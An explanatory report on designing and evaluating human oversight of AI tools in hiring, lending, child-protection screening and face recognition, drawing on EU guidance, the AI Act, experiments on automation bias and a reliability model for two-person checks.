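In the hiring case by Gaube and colleagues, a hiring manager reviews individual applicants, a technician watches the system's benchmarks, and compliance officers judge whether reported problems are fairness issues. The hiring manager also uses the scores to decide whom to interview. Sterz and colleagues warn against combining oversight with this kind of decision-making. A manager whose job is to invite only the best candidates has a conflict if the only remedy for unfairness is to invite people who look weaker on paper.

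The chain follows Sterz and colleagues here. It appoints two part-time reviewers who report to the compliance department and have no vacancies to fill. This makes them independent of recruitment, but people outside recruitment may know less about what makes a good baker or forklift driver, so the chain chooses reviewers who have worked in its shops and warehouses. An analyst calculates the monthly rates, and one named compliance officer decides what to do about them. Naming one person matters because, when Gaube and colleagues filled in their template for hiring, they found that two designated overseers might each leave a problem to the other.

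The conditions also give a reason to choose varied reviewers, because epistemic access sometimes requires social or cultural knowledge, according to Sterz and colleagues. A reviewer who understands the accents that the software garbles, or knows what a Romanian catering diploma involves, can recognise errors that her colleague would miss. This is a reason to recruit people with different knowledge, which may or may not correlate with ethnic origin. Neither paper measures how many more of the 200 wrong outputs a mixed pair would find.

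### Give them information and powers

Each reviewer sees the CV, the recording, the transcript and the job criteria, but doesn't see the score until she has recorded her own judgment. The EDPS and Sterz et al. both suggest this order, because people who see a score first tend to notice the evidence that fits it. The drawback is that people accept a system less readily when they have to think about the case first.

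After the reviewer has judged the file, the software shows her its score and the main reasons for it. Explanations shown earlier can mislead her. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for invented patients. They chose less accurately when the software recommended the wrong treatment and gave a limited but easily understood explanation.

AESIA recommends that the system record both its proposal and the person's final decision. The analyst can then calculate shortlisting rates before and after review. If the software shortlists men and women at the same rate but the reviewers don't, the reviewers have introduced the gap.

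A reviewer can hold back a rejection letter, correct the transcript and have the software score it again, or ignore the score and assess the applicant herself. She must be able to use these powers in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers had the authority to change the category, but the EDPS reports that they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes.

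People without real options may also feel less involved in the outcome. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on overseeing a drone, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one and saw themselves as less of a cause of the drone's crash. These findings concern what people felt and don't show that they detected fewer problems, but they suggest that an employer who takes away reviewers' options can't expect them to feel responsible for the results.

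Targets can undermine reviewers' intentions. According to the EDPS, staff reviewing debt notices in Australia's automated Robodebt scheme had the power and understanding to correct them, but management rewarded them for the number of notices they issued, and many processed notices without proper review. The chain therefore sets no hourly target for files and doesn't count overrides against a reviewer's pay. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* adds that a satisfying job can encourage the right intentions, though designers may be unable to stop someone who means harm.

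### Set the escalation rule

An escalation rule sets how many objections it takes to stop an output or send it for another review. At the chain, one objection is enough to hold a rejection letter. The other reviewer then judges the file without seeing her colleague's opinion. If they disagree, the applicant gets an interview, because the chain considers an unnecessary interview less serious than a wrongful rejection. Both reviewers must agree to remove someone from the shortlist.

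At the error rates above, readers would raise about 120 objections a month from the alerts and the random sample. Second readings would add 10 hours to the 140 hours. A second reader helps less when both readers make the same mistakes, and the section on face recognition gives the calculation.

The chain sets a separate rule for the monthly totals. The analyst must notify the compliance officer if women's shortlisting rate for any job falls below 85% of men's and the gap exceeds two standard errors. If the officer can't explain the gap within two weeks, they must suspend scoring for that job. These values are invented, and another employer could defend different ones. A fixed threshold stops people from putting off an unwelcome decision, but a smaller gap that persists for a year also deserves attention. Gaube and colleagues recommend clear guidelines on whether and when to act, although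 the overseers in their hiring case intervene at their own discretion.

Sterz and colleagues point out that someone who must file a report after each override may let a doubtful output stand if she can't explain her doubt well. So the chain asks reviewers for a one-line explanation in every case, whether or not they agree with the software.

### Test the overseers

AESIA proposes a "forced error" mode, in which the software deliberately produces some wrong outputs and the deployer records who notices. AESIA would allow this only in test environments, because planted errors in live work could lead to real ones. The EDPS instead recommends planting errors during normal work to keep people alert, as in X-ray screening.

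For hiring, the live method seems better. Each planted file can belong to an invented applicant, and the software can remove it before anyone sends a letter, so a missed error harms no real person. Reviewers are also probably more careful than usual when they know they are taking a test.

A small test gives only a rough estimate of how many errors a reviewer catches. If she catches 10 of 20 planted errors, her true detection rate could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%, while catching 50 of 100 narrows the range to about 40% to 60%. The chain therefore plants 100 errors, along with 100 sound outputs to measure mistaken overrides. Reviewing all 200 files takes her about 17 hours, which the chain can spread over a year.

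Someone must decide the correct answers in advance, which is easy for a garbled transcript but hard for an unusual career. The EDPS advises organisations to give overseers criteria for judgments that have no objective answer. The chain could have three store managers judge each test file separately and use only the files on which they agree. This makes the test fairer but leaves out the cases where judgment matters most.

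The chain also needs to test the analyst. It can give her a month of invented totals with a gap hidden in one type of job and see whether she finds it. The EDPS cites research in which people who encountered system failures during training later showed less automation bias, so the chain can also use the results in training.

### Review the arrangement

Even well-designed oversight can get worse over time. Reviewers get used to software that is right 98% of the time, and Gaube and colleagues warn that relying on AI can erode the expertise people need to oversee it. The chain's reviewers at least stay in practice by judging each file before they see the score. Every six months, the chain also checks whether the flagged files still contain enough errors to justify reading them. If the supplier improves the transcription and the share of wrong outputs among these files falls from 12% to 4%, the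 same reviewers will again do more harm than good by reviewing them.

The EDPS wants outside auditors to examine how often overseers follow the system, whether they have enough time, and whether the organisation welcomes challenges. It also sets out Johann Laux's six principles, which rest on the idea of "institutionalised distrust". Democracies don't assume that officials are wise and honest. They set terms of office, divide powers and let courts review decisions, which gives citizens better grounds for trust. Laux proposes treating human overseers in the same way. Applied to the supermarket chain, his principles would mean:

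- **Justification:** the chain publishes its reasons for using the software and what it expects to gain.
- **Periodic mandates:** it changes its outside auditor every few years, so that the auditor doesn't grow too close to the company.
- **Collective decisions:** no single reviewer has the last word on a disputed file.
- **Limited competence:** each body has a narrow task, so the people who set the cut-off don't also audit its effects.
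- **Accountability:** applicants can challenge a decision in court.
- **Transparency:** the chain discloses how its oversight works and how well its reviewers did in tests.

Sterz and colleagues set out four conditions for a good overseer, including good intentions. Laux sets out six principles for protecting applicants if the overseer is biased, careless or loyal to the wrong people. An employer can use the conditions to choose and train its reviewers, and the principles to limit the damage when it chooses badly.

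Some of the principles conflict with other advice. A new auditor needs time to learn how the software fails, so frequent rotation can make auditors less competent. Shared decisions can spread responsibility so thinly that nobody acts, a risk Gaube and colleagues noticed in their own hiring case.

The EDPS mentions a study indicating that Laux's distrust-based approach might also fail if the organisation's own norms are biased. If recruiters, reviewers and compliance staff all believe that mothers won't want night shifts, a second reader will tend to confirm the first one's mistake. People from outside the company, such as union representatives or former applicants, might question that belief. The EDPS recommends giving workers' representatives and affected communities "a seat at the table" in the design and use of hiring systems, and including ways for applicants to report errors.

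### The draft European standard

A draft European standard, prEN 18229-3, covers much of the same ground. The German standards institute published the contents list in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) and sells the full draft from €105.20. Several headings correspond to parts of the chain's design:

| Heading in the draft | Example from the supermarket chain |
|---|---|
| Retrospective review measures | The analyst compares last month's shortlisting rates |
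| Alert-triggered intervention measures | A poor recording sends the file to a reviewer |
| Continuous monitoring measures | A technician watches transcription error rates on a dashboard |
| Testing for automation bias | Reviewers receive planted files |
| Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention | This doesn't arise, because letters can wait a week |

The examples are based on the ordinary meaning of the headings, but the clauses beneath them may require something different. For example, real-time intervention would be infeasible for software that blocks card payments within milliseconds. Gaube and colleagues suggest building guardrails into systems before deployment if they are too complex to oversee in real time. Readers can't tell from the heading alone which solution the draft favours.

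The draft has a separate heading on testing for automation bias, whereas Article 14 of the AI Act mentions only awareness of it. The part on automation bias and human factors takes up less than a page. Headings on reviewers' competency and independence appear only under remote biometric identification, and no heading mentions the diversity of overseers. According to DIN, the draft is primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. It would therefore guide the software company more directly than the supermarket chain.

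In December 2025, AESIA still listed human oversight as part of a planned standard that also covered logging and transparency. According to DIN, its project on a separate part for human oversight began on 29 May 2026. DIN published the draft on 7 August, and the German public enquiry closed on 7 October 2026. According to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025), anyone in a participating country may comment during such an enquiry, even without belonging to a national standards body. The drafters then meet to resolve the comments before final validation.

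No result of the enquiry appears to have been public by early December 2026, and the oversight standard was still a draft. The quality management standard is a rough guide to what may happen next. It failed at its enquiry in January 2026, and *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (Ingenieros.es, 2026) reports the Commission's announcement on 19 October that the Official Journal had published the reference to the finished version. If the oversight standard also needed nine months after its enquiry, it would arrive in mid-2027, about five months before the duties for hiring tools begin.

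On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

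## Whether reviewers correct biased advice in hiring, lending and child protection

The supermarket chain's plan depends on reviewers rejecting the software's bad advice. Two large experiments on hiring and lending tested how people respond to biased advice. In the European experiment, professionals mostly ignored the AI, yet its bias still shifted their choices. In the American one, people followed the AI so closely that their choices reproduced its bias. Child protection workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, seem to have done better, though researchers disagree about whether they corrected the software or were corrected by it.

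### The Joint Research Centre experiment

In 2023, researchers at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service, studied whether human oversight prevents discrimination when professionals use AI to choose between applicants. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment, and a longer report by the same team, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), gives more detail.

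The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. Each applicant did two tasks. In the first, which stood in for a job, they added up sets of four numbers for five minutes and got 61 sums right on average. The second stood in for a loan. The researchers lent each applicant 100 points, worth €4.30, to invest in a project that returned 300. Applicants could then repay any amount of the 300. They repaid 108 on average.

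The team used these results to train AI models that predicted, from a few personal details, who would score in the top 30% on each task. The "fair" models used age, education, income and an "interview score" from a questionnaire about motivation and self-confidence. The "generic" models used the same details plus gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers had first tried a software toolkit for reducing bias, but couldn't get it to protect gender and nationality at the same time, so they removed both. This lowered accuracy from about 92% to 85% in lending and from 91% to 85% in hiring. All four figures may be too high, because the team kept no separate data for a final test.

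The deciders were 1,411 human resources (HR) and banking professionals in the two countries. Of these, 460 had no AI, 474 had the fair AI and 477 had the generic AI. Each decider chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. They could see each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. Those with an AI also saw a grade for each characteristic it used, shown as plus and minus signs, and an overall grade. The researchers told users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and told users of the fair AI that relying on it would prevent discrimination.

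HR staff and bankers earned more if they chose well. The HR staff received 4 points for every arithmetic problem that one of their chosen applicants had completed, minus a fixed wage, and the bankers received whatever one of their borrowers had repaid.

| | No AI | Fair AI | Generic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on gender bias | Deciders favoured women | No clear preference | Choices shifted towards men |
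| Effect on nationality bias | Deciders favoured Germans | Little change | Stronger preference for Germans |
| Points repaid per 100 lent | 109 | 107 | 110 |
| Points repaid if bankers had followed the AI | – | 115 | 120 |
| Sums completed by the person hired | 59 | 60 | 60 |
| Sums completed if HR staff had followed the AI | – | 61 | 65 |

Without AI, deciders overall favoured women, although 51% had said beforehand that they preferred male applicants. The preference for women came from HR staff, since bankers showed no gender bias. This preference disappeared among deciders who used the fair AI. The two publications differ on the effect of the generic AI. In the 2024 paper, Gaudeul and colleagues write that it led to discrimination against women. In the results chapter of the longer report, they write that it reduced the bias against men overall, and reversed it into bias against women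 only among male deciders.

Nationality bias was harder to remove. Before seeing any applicants, Germans said they preferred Germans, and Italians said they preferred Italians. This bias also appeared in the choices people made without AI, although mainly among Germans. The fair AI left the Germans' preference unchanged. It gave no grade for nationality, so its advice favoured neither nationality, and participants could still see where each applicant came from.

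Deciders followed the advice only weakly. Even when the AI rated one applicant far above the other, they chose the higher-rated applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They followed the fair AI no more often than the generic one and, when asked afterwards, did not rate it as any fairer. They also did no better than if they had chosen applicants at random.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that their deciders showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. The label fits because the deciders rejected advice that would have earned them more. But a reviewer who ignores most of an AI's advice can still be influenced by its bias. The generic AI's low grades for Italian nationality made deciders less likely to choose Italians, even after the researchers accounted for the applicants' other characteristics.

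The researchers also tested whether prejudiced people might treat a fair AI's advice as a neutral baseline and then adjust it to suit their own preferences more precisely than they could unaided. They found no sign of this, as deciders' own preferences had about the same influence with either AI as without one.

Thirteen deciders volunteered for interviews afterwards, and several put their employer's interests ahead of fairness. "A bank is there to make money, not to help people," one told Gaudeul and colleagues. Some would have accepted a discriminatory recommendation if it fitted the company's strategy. Most did not know whether their company had any organised way of preventing discrimination. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. With only thirteen volunteers, the interviews can't show how common these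 views are, but they suggest that a reviewer may recognise discrimination and still not think it is her job to stop it.

### The University of Washington experiment

Participants in the American experiment were much more willing to follow an AI. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, recruited people online in the United States to screen CVs for 16 occupations, half of them well-paid and high-status, such as nurse practitioner, and half low-paid, such as housekeeper. The analysis covers 528 people and 1,526 hiring scenarios.

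In each scenario, participants had four minutes to choose three of five male candidates for interview. Two candidates were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. The researchers gave these four work histories that other people had rated as about equally good, and signalled race through names and membership of student and cultural associations. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any scenario in which a participant chose him. Every remaining selection therefore included two candidates from one racial group and one from the other.

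Everyone first completed a scenario without AI. They then completed three more, in random order, with different simulated recommendations:

- **Neutral:** the AI recommended one White candidate and one from the other group.
- **Moderately biased:** the AI favoured one group at rates based on how three real language models had ranked similar CVs.
- **Severely biased:** the AI recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other.

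Some participants saw moderate advice that favoured White candidates, as the real models had done, and others saw the same bias reversed. The direction of the severe bias also varied. It either matched American stereotypes, by favouring White men for high-status jobs and other men for low-status ones, or contradicted them. The table shows how often the AI favoured White candidates and how likely people were to do the same:

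| AI advice | High-status jobs: AI | High-status jobs: people | Low-status jobs: AI | Low-status jobs: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderate, towards White men | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Moderate, towards other men | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Severe, towards White men | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Severe, towards other men | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

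When the bias was moderate, people favoured White candidates at rates that did not differ significantly from the AI's. They resisted severe bias a little, but still chose the group the AI favoured about 85% to 90% of the time. The moderate condition matters more for employers because its rates came from real models. But those models date from around 2024, and a hiring tool in use today could have a larger, smaller or different bias.

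Matching rates don't prove that people followed the AI in every scenario. If the AI and the participants both favoured White men in three scenarios out of four, they might not have been the same three. Under severe bias the advice always favoured the same group, so the results from that condition are stronger evidence that people followed the AI.

Scepticism offered only limited protection against biased advice. When the AI was severely biased against White men, participants who rated its recommendations as poor were still about 45 percentage points less likely to favour White men for high-status jobs than when they had no AI. Participants who called the advice unimportant changed their choices by about 4 points when severe bias matched stereotypes, but by 49 when it contradicted them. These results are exploratory, and the researchers treat them as leads for further work. In the same analysis,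 neither hiring experience nor familiarity with AI in hiring made a clear difference.

Taking an implicit association test before screening CVs may have helped. The test measures how quickly people connect ideas, such as a racial group and high status, and employers use similar tests in unconscious bias training. Participants who took it first were about 13% more likely to choose Black or Hispanic candidates for high-status jobs.

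The evidence for the 13% figure is weak. Taking the test first had a statistically significant effect on the overall difference between high-status and low-status jobs, but none of the comparisons between individual groups was significant. The effect was also on people's preferences across all conditions, including those without biased advice, so the test may have changed which candidates people favoured without making them any better at resisting an AI.

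### Why one group ignored the AI and the other followed it

The most likely explanation is how much the applicants differed. In the Washington experiment, the four qualified candidates were about equally good, so the AI's recommendation in effect broke a tie, and participants could accept it without choosing anyone worse. In the European experiment, applicants could differ in six ways. The people deciding had also just stated which characteristics mattered to them, and the researchers had shown them a summary of their answers. A banker who had listed high income as her top priority had a reason to choose the applicant who earned more, even if the AI recommended someone else.

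Real employers face both situations. An applicant who scores 90 and one who scores 20 may differ in obvious ways, but a reviewer at the supermarket chain has little basis for choosing between applicants who score 58 and 61. Biased advice probably has the most influence near the cut-off, where a small effect on the reviewer's judgement decides who gets an interview. Neither experiment tested whether it helps for reviewers to judge a file before seeing the score, as the chain's reviewers do.

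How the AI presented its advice could also matter. European deciders could see a plus sign next to "male" and a minus sign next to "female", and had read a warning about discrimination. Wilson and colleagues hid the purpose of their study, telling participants it was about whether AI recommendations resembled human ones and saved time. A warning might explain why the European deciders resisted the generic AI, but not why they resisted the fair AI just as much after the researchers had told them it would prevent discrimination.

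Pay is a less convincing explanation. Wilson and colleagues paid everyone $8.65 regardless of how well they chose, so participants had no financial reason to question the AI. The European participants had a financial reason to follow the generic AI but didn't. However, they received no feedback showing that it was right, and following it would have earned them only slightly more, on average about 43 cents for a banker and 84 cents for an HR professional.

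The strength of the bias does not explain much either. The severe bias condition in the American experiment was extreme, but people also closely followed moderately biased advice. The participants differed too, as the European decision-makers worked in HR or banking, while Wilson and colleagues recruited from the general public.

The experiments differ in all these ways at once, so nobody can say how much each difference contributed. A useful next experiment would keep the Washington recommendations but make the favoured candidates clearly worse. If people still chose them 90% of the time, the tie-breaking explanation would be wrong.

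### Child protection in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, began using the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. When someone reports that a child may be neglected, a call screener decides whether the county should investigate. Staff make more than 80 screening decisions a day, according to the county's Department of Human Services (Allegheny County DHS, 2024). The screener reads the allegations and the family's records and then runs the tool, which calculates a risk score from 1 to 20.

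Allegheny County DHS's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* page describes the score as the likelihood that a child will experience harm within two years. More precisely, the tool predicts whether a court will remove the child from home within two years if the county investigates. Removal also depends on the decisions of investigators and judges, so a score could reflect their biases as well as the danger to the child.

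Screeners may disagree with the score. But if it is above 17 and the report involves a child aged 16 or under, the screener sees a high-risk notice instead of a number, and the default is to investigate. A supervisor must approve any decision not to investigate.

For a time, a technical fault made the tool show some incorrect scores, which let researchers see how screeners handled bad advice. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) found that screeners made decisions closer to the scores after the tool was introduced, but followed incorrect scores less often than correct ones. Cheng and colleagues (2022) calculated that the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap in investigation rates between Black and White children, and reported that screeners reduced this gap to 9%.

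In 2022, an Associated Press investigation, republished by the Pulitzer Center, reported the second group's research and raised concerns that such tools could reinforce racial disparities. Allegheny County replied that several points in the article were inaccurate. Its Department of Human Services says the researchers, who were at Carnegie Mellon University, also responded to inaccuracies in the coverage of their work.

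The more substantial dispute is about what to compare the 9% with. The 20% is for a county where the algorithm decides alone, which has never been the case in Allegheny. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, object that this comparison is purely theoretical. They instead compare decisions made with the tool to screeners' decisions before it existed, using almost 80,000 reports, mostly of neglect, from 2010 to 2019.

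Before the county introduced the tool, it was 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child than one involving a White child. Afterwards, the gap narrowed by 3.3 points overall and by 6 points, or 65%, among reports with the highest scores. Rittenhouse and colleagues attribute much of this to the default rule for high scores, which makes it harder for a screener to dismiss a serious case. The racial gap in removals from home within three months also fell by about 1.7 points, although this estimate is less certain.

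A smaller gap could come from worse decisions about everyone, so the researchers also looked for mistakes. They counted a decision as a miss if a screener closed a report and the county placed a child from that family in foster care within six months. Misses fell by 22% for White children and 11% for Black children. Investigations that confirmed no allegation, one measure of unnecessary intrusion, fell by 18% for both groups.

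These findings call for caution, partly because two of the three researchers, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, belonged to the team that built the tool. The overall gap in investigation rates fell sharply in the first year and then partly returned, although the improvement among high-risk reports lasted. Some other policy introduced in 2016 could also have affected Black and White families differently, though the researchers know of no such policy. If investigators remove Black children too readily, foster care placement is a flawed measure of which decisions were mistakes.

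The two sets of findings can both be true. If the algorithm alone would produce a gap of about 20 points, and people alone produced one of about 11, then people and software together produced a smaller gap than either would have separately. Screeners would have corrected some of the tool's disparity, while the tool and its default rule would have reduced some of theirs. However, the studies used different years and methods, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

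Screeners may have resisted wrong scores because they had already read the allegations and knew things about the case that a score couldn't convey. The participants in the Washington experiment had only four minutes and four similar CVs. Workers elsewhere also rely on their knowledge of the case. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman and colleagues, 2026) analyses transcripts of caseworkers' discussions in Douglas County. The caseworkers ignored middling scores and paid attention to extreme ones. When they disagreed with a score, they argued that the algorithm gave too much weight to a family's history and lacked context. They rarely changed a decision to match the score. Their reasons might reflect good judgment or be excuses for keeping to a first impression, and the discussions alone don't show which.

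The strongest evidence that such tools can help comes from a randomised trial in another area, in which Grimon and Mills (2022) gave child protection workers access to risk scores for some cases and not for others. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, access to the scores reduced both hospital admissions for child injuries and racial disparities in contact with child protection services. However, only 4% of the children in that system were Black, while about half of the reports in Allegheny County involved Black children.

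Research on race also leaves other harms unexamined. Fortune (2023) reported that a Pittsburgh lawyer, Robin Frank, had complained to the US Justice Department on behalf of a father with an intellectual disability who was trying to get his daughter back from foster care. Families who are not shown their scores may also have no chance to correct a mistake. Oregon did not share its scores. Larimer County, Colorado, was testing a similar tool in 2022 and planned to show families their scores if it adopted the tool. WHYY's *An algorithm that screens for child neglect raises concerns* quotes a manager there, Thad Paul, who considered it unethical to withhold them.

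Allegheny County still uses its tool, according to the county's web page as it stood on 31 October 2026.

### Ben Green's objection to human oversight

Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, opposes relying on people to catch an algorithm's mistakes. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. He also argued that the promise of human oversight makes flawed tools seem acceptable and lets agencies and vendors blame the person overseeing the tool when something goes wrong.

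Green would replace this with institutional review. A government agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public could then review and reject the proposal before the agency adopted the tool.

The two experiments support Green's first claim, for different reasons. Participants in the Washington experiment passed on the AI's bias almost unchanged. The European professionals were more independent, but used that independence partly to favour applicants from their own country. Allegheny is a counterexample, because screeners there were less likely to follow wrong scores. But much of the improvement among high-risk cases seems to come from a rule about defaults and supervisors, which is closer to what Green means by an institutional safeguard than to individual vigilance.

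Neither experiment tested the second claim. A test would have to show whether agencies buy questionable tools more often, or the public objects to them less, when officials promise that a person will make the final decision. The Allegheny case only illustrates the claim. Rittenhouse and colleagues dismiss the 20% gap partly because the tool "was not designed to be used without human supervision". That is a reasonable point about the tool's actual effects, but it is also the kind of reassurance that Green distrusts, because it can make a large racial gap in the scores seem unimportant.

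One reply to Green is that oversight has purposes besides catching errors. *Better Together?* (Corrêa and colleagues, 2025) identifies three ways the literature connects human oversight to fairness: people can reduce bias and error, they can be held accountable when a machine cannot, and they can bring empathy and attention to individual circumstances. An applicant might reasonably want a person to hear her explanation even if that person makes as many mistakes as the software. But a right to be heard means little if the listener puts the bank first, as some of the professionals Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed did. Naming a responsible person also doesn't help the applicant if that person had no realistic chance of noticing the problem.

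Johann Laux's institutionalised distrust, which the supermarket chain applied, is a compromise that keeps human overseers without relying on any one of them. The Joint Research Centre reached a similar position after its experiment. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) calls for a move from individual oversight to an integrated system that addresses both human and AI biases and continuously monitors the decisions people and AI make together.

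These positions are closer than they appear, because Green would let agencies rely on human reviewers once they had proved that the reviewers help. The EU AI Act requires overseers to be competent but doesn't require proof that they help. The evidence from these three cases justifies Green's demand, at least for tools that can lead to people being denied a job or a loan, or losing custody of a child.

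Institutional review has to examine the people using the software as well as the software itself. Reviewers who examined only the AI would have caught the severe bias in the Washington experiment by counting its recommendations by race. In the European experiment, they might have approved the fair AI and missed the German deciders' preference for Germans. An agency could find this kind of problem by having its own staff use the tool on test cases and comparing their final decisions for each group.

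Allegheny County also shows how hard it is to finish a review before a tool goes into use. The county consulted the community and commissioned an ethical review and independent evaluations. But the evaluation of the tool's impact appeared in 2019, almost three years after screeners started using it. Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) reported that the tool had changed which referred children the county investigated but had not increased the overall share investigated. Nobody could have measured these effects without using the tool on some real cases. A limited pilot with a fixed end date would fit Green's proposal better than full adoption followed by evaluation.

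It is also unclear how far the proposal extends to private companies. Voters can reasonably expect a say in how their county investigates families, but a supermarket chain has no electorate, so a regulator or works council would have to take the voters' place.

### What mixed samples can show about diverse teams

Half of the participants in the European experiment were women, and almost equal numbers were German and Italian. This makes the experiment useful for comparing individuals, but it can't show whether a diverse team would have made better decisions, because everyone decided alone and the researchers never combined their judgments.

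The comparison by gender suggests that who reviews an AI's advice could matter. The generic AI turned men's preference for female applicants into a preference for male ones, and affected women's choices less. A bank using that AI might therefore reduce the AI's influence by having more female reviewers. But changing the mix of reviewers would not correct every bias. Without AI, male and female decision-makers both favoured women, so mixing them would not have cancelled that preference.

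The findings on nationality are less clear. Gaudeul and colleagues write in one passage of the longer report that the generic AI changed Italian deciders' choices more than Germans', and in another that it influenced Germans more. A bank could not tell from these passages whether Italian reviewers would protect better against an AI that marks Italians down.

Even if two groups of reviewers have opposite biases, mixing them may balance the totals while leaving individual decisions biased. Suppose German reviewers choose the German applicant in 60% of equally matched German and Italian pairs, while Italian reviewers do so in 40%. If a bank divides its files evenly between the two groups, each nationality wins half the time overall, but an Italian applicant has a 40% chance with a German reviewer and a 60% chance with an Italian one. The actual deciders were less evenly balanced, since Italians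 who worked without AI showed no clear preference for either nationality. If the Italian reviewers in this example chose each nationality half the time, Germans would win 55% of the pairs overall.

If several people judged the same file, the result could change in ways that can't be predicted from these experiments. A colleague might point out a bias, or everyone might defer to the most senior person.

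The experiment provides little evidence about detection, because participants did not have to flag discriminatory advice. The closest measure is how fair they thought the AI was. Women gave slightly lower ratings than men, but they could have been more critical of both the fair and the generic AI. If women were better at recognising discrimination, the gap between their ratings of the two systems should be larger than the gap between men's, but the researchers did not report that comparison.

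The other two cases offer even less evidence about diversity. In the Washington experiment, about half of the participants were women, 70% were White and 21% were Black (some belonged to more than one group). Wilson and colleagues analysed participants' beliefs and experience but not whether their race or gender affected how they responded to the AI, so it remains unknown whether Black participants were more likely than White ones to resist advice against Black candidates. In Allegheny County, Rittenhouse and colleagues tracked 29 individual screeners and found that the racial gaps in their decisions varied less from screener to screener after the tool was introduced. The data identified screeners by number but did not include their race, gender or background.

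## Two-person checks of face recognition matches

Everyone in the hiring and lending experiments decided alone. The EU AI Act requires more than one person to check the results of one kind of system, remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance by comparing, for example, their faces with a database. Under Article 14(5), quoted on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not cover software that only checks whether a traveller matches her own passport photo.

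Suppose a football club uses face recognition at its stadium gates to find supporters it has banned, and data protection law allows this. The software matches a man in the queue to a photo of a banned supporter. Stewards must not turn him away until two people have each compared his face with the photo and agreed that it shows him. If the match is false, these two people are his main protection.

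A recital explains that the rule exists because an incorrect match can have serious consequences for the person. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73* page, the two people can be from the same organisation or different ones, and one can be the person operating the system. The rule should not cause unnecessary burden or delay, and it can be enough for the system to log both checks automatically. The club could therefore use its camera operator and a steward at the next desk.

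EU or national law can exempt law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum uses from the rule where applying it would be disproportionate, though the other oversight duties remain. But police forces and border agencies are obvious users of face recognition, and a false match can do someone far more harm at a police station than at a football ground.

The Act doesn't require the two people to differ from each other. Whether they should differ depends on how often they would miss the same false matches.

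### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose each reviewer catches a share *p* of the false matches, and one reviewer's misses have no connection with another's. The chance that all *n* reviewers miss a false match is then (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, so the chance that at least one catches it is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

Two reviewers who each catch half of the false matches would together catch 75%, and three would catch 87.5%. This calculation depends only on the number of reviewers and their skill.

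Now suppose that half of the false matches involve older faces and half involve younger ones. Reviewer A catches 80% of the false matches with older faces and 20% of those with younger faces. Reviewer B is the reverse. Each catches 50% overall, but the pairs they form perform very differently:

| Pair | Older faces: at least one catches | Younger faces: at least one catches | Average: at least one catches | Average: both catch |
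|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two reviewers like A | 96% | 36% | 66% | 34% |
| A with B | 84% | 84% | 84% | 16% |
| Formula for unrelated misses | – | – | 75% | 25% |

Type A checkers miss 20% of older faces and 80% of younger ones, so two of them both miss 4% of older faces (0.2 × 0.2) and 64% of younger ones (0.8 × 0.8). Type B checkers have the opposite rates, so a pair with one of each type both miss 16% of either kind (0.2 × 0.8). Two type A checkers don't confer or copy each other's answers, and they share errors only because they find the same faces difficult.

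This result comes from software engineering. Some safety-critical systems run several programs that separate teams have written to the same specification, in the hope that the programs won't all fail on the same input. In 1985, Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee showed why they fail together more often than the simple formula predicts. Let *m* be the chance that a reviewer of a given kind misses a particular case. If some cases are harder than others, *m* varies, and two reviewers of that kind both miss a case with probability

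$$\bar{m}^2 + \mathrm{Var}(m)$$

For two As, the average of *m* is 0.5 and its variance is 0.09, which gives 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34. A variance can't be negative, so two reviewers of the same kind never do better than the formula and usually do worse.

Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model in 1989 to programs that teams had developed by different methods. The variance then becomes a covariance:

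$$\bar{m}_A\,\bar{m}_B + \mathrm{Cov}(m_A, m_B)$$

The covariance is negative when one reviewer tends to be strong where the other is weak. For A and B it is −0.09, so they both miss only 16% of cases. A club can therefore catch more errors with a pair like this than with two equally accurate reviewers whose errors are unrelated.

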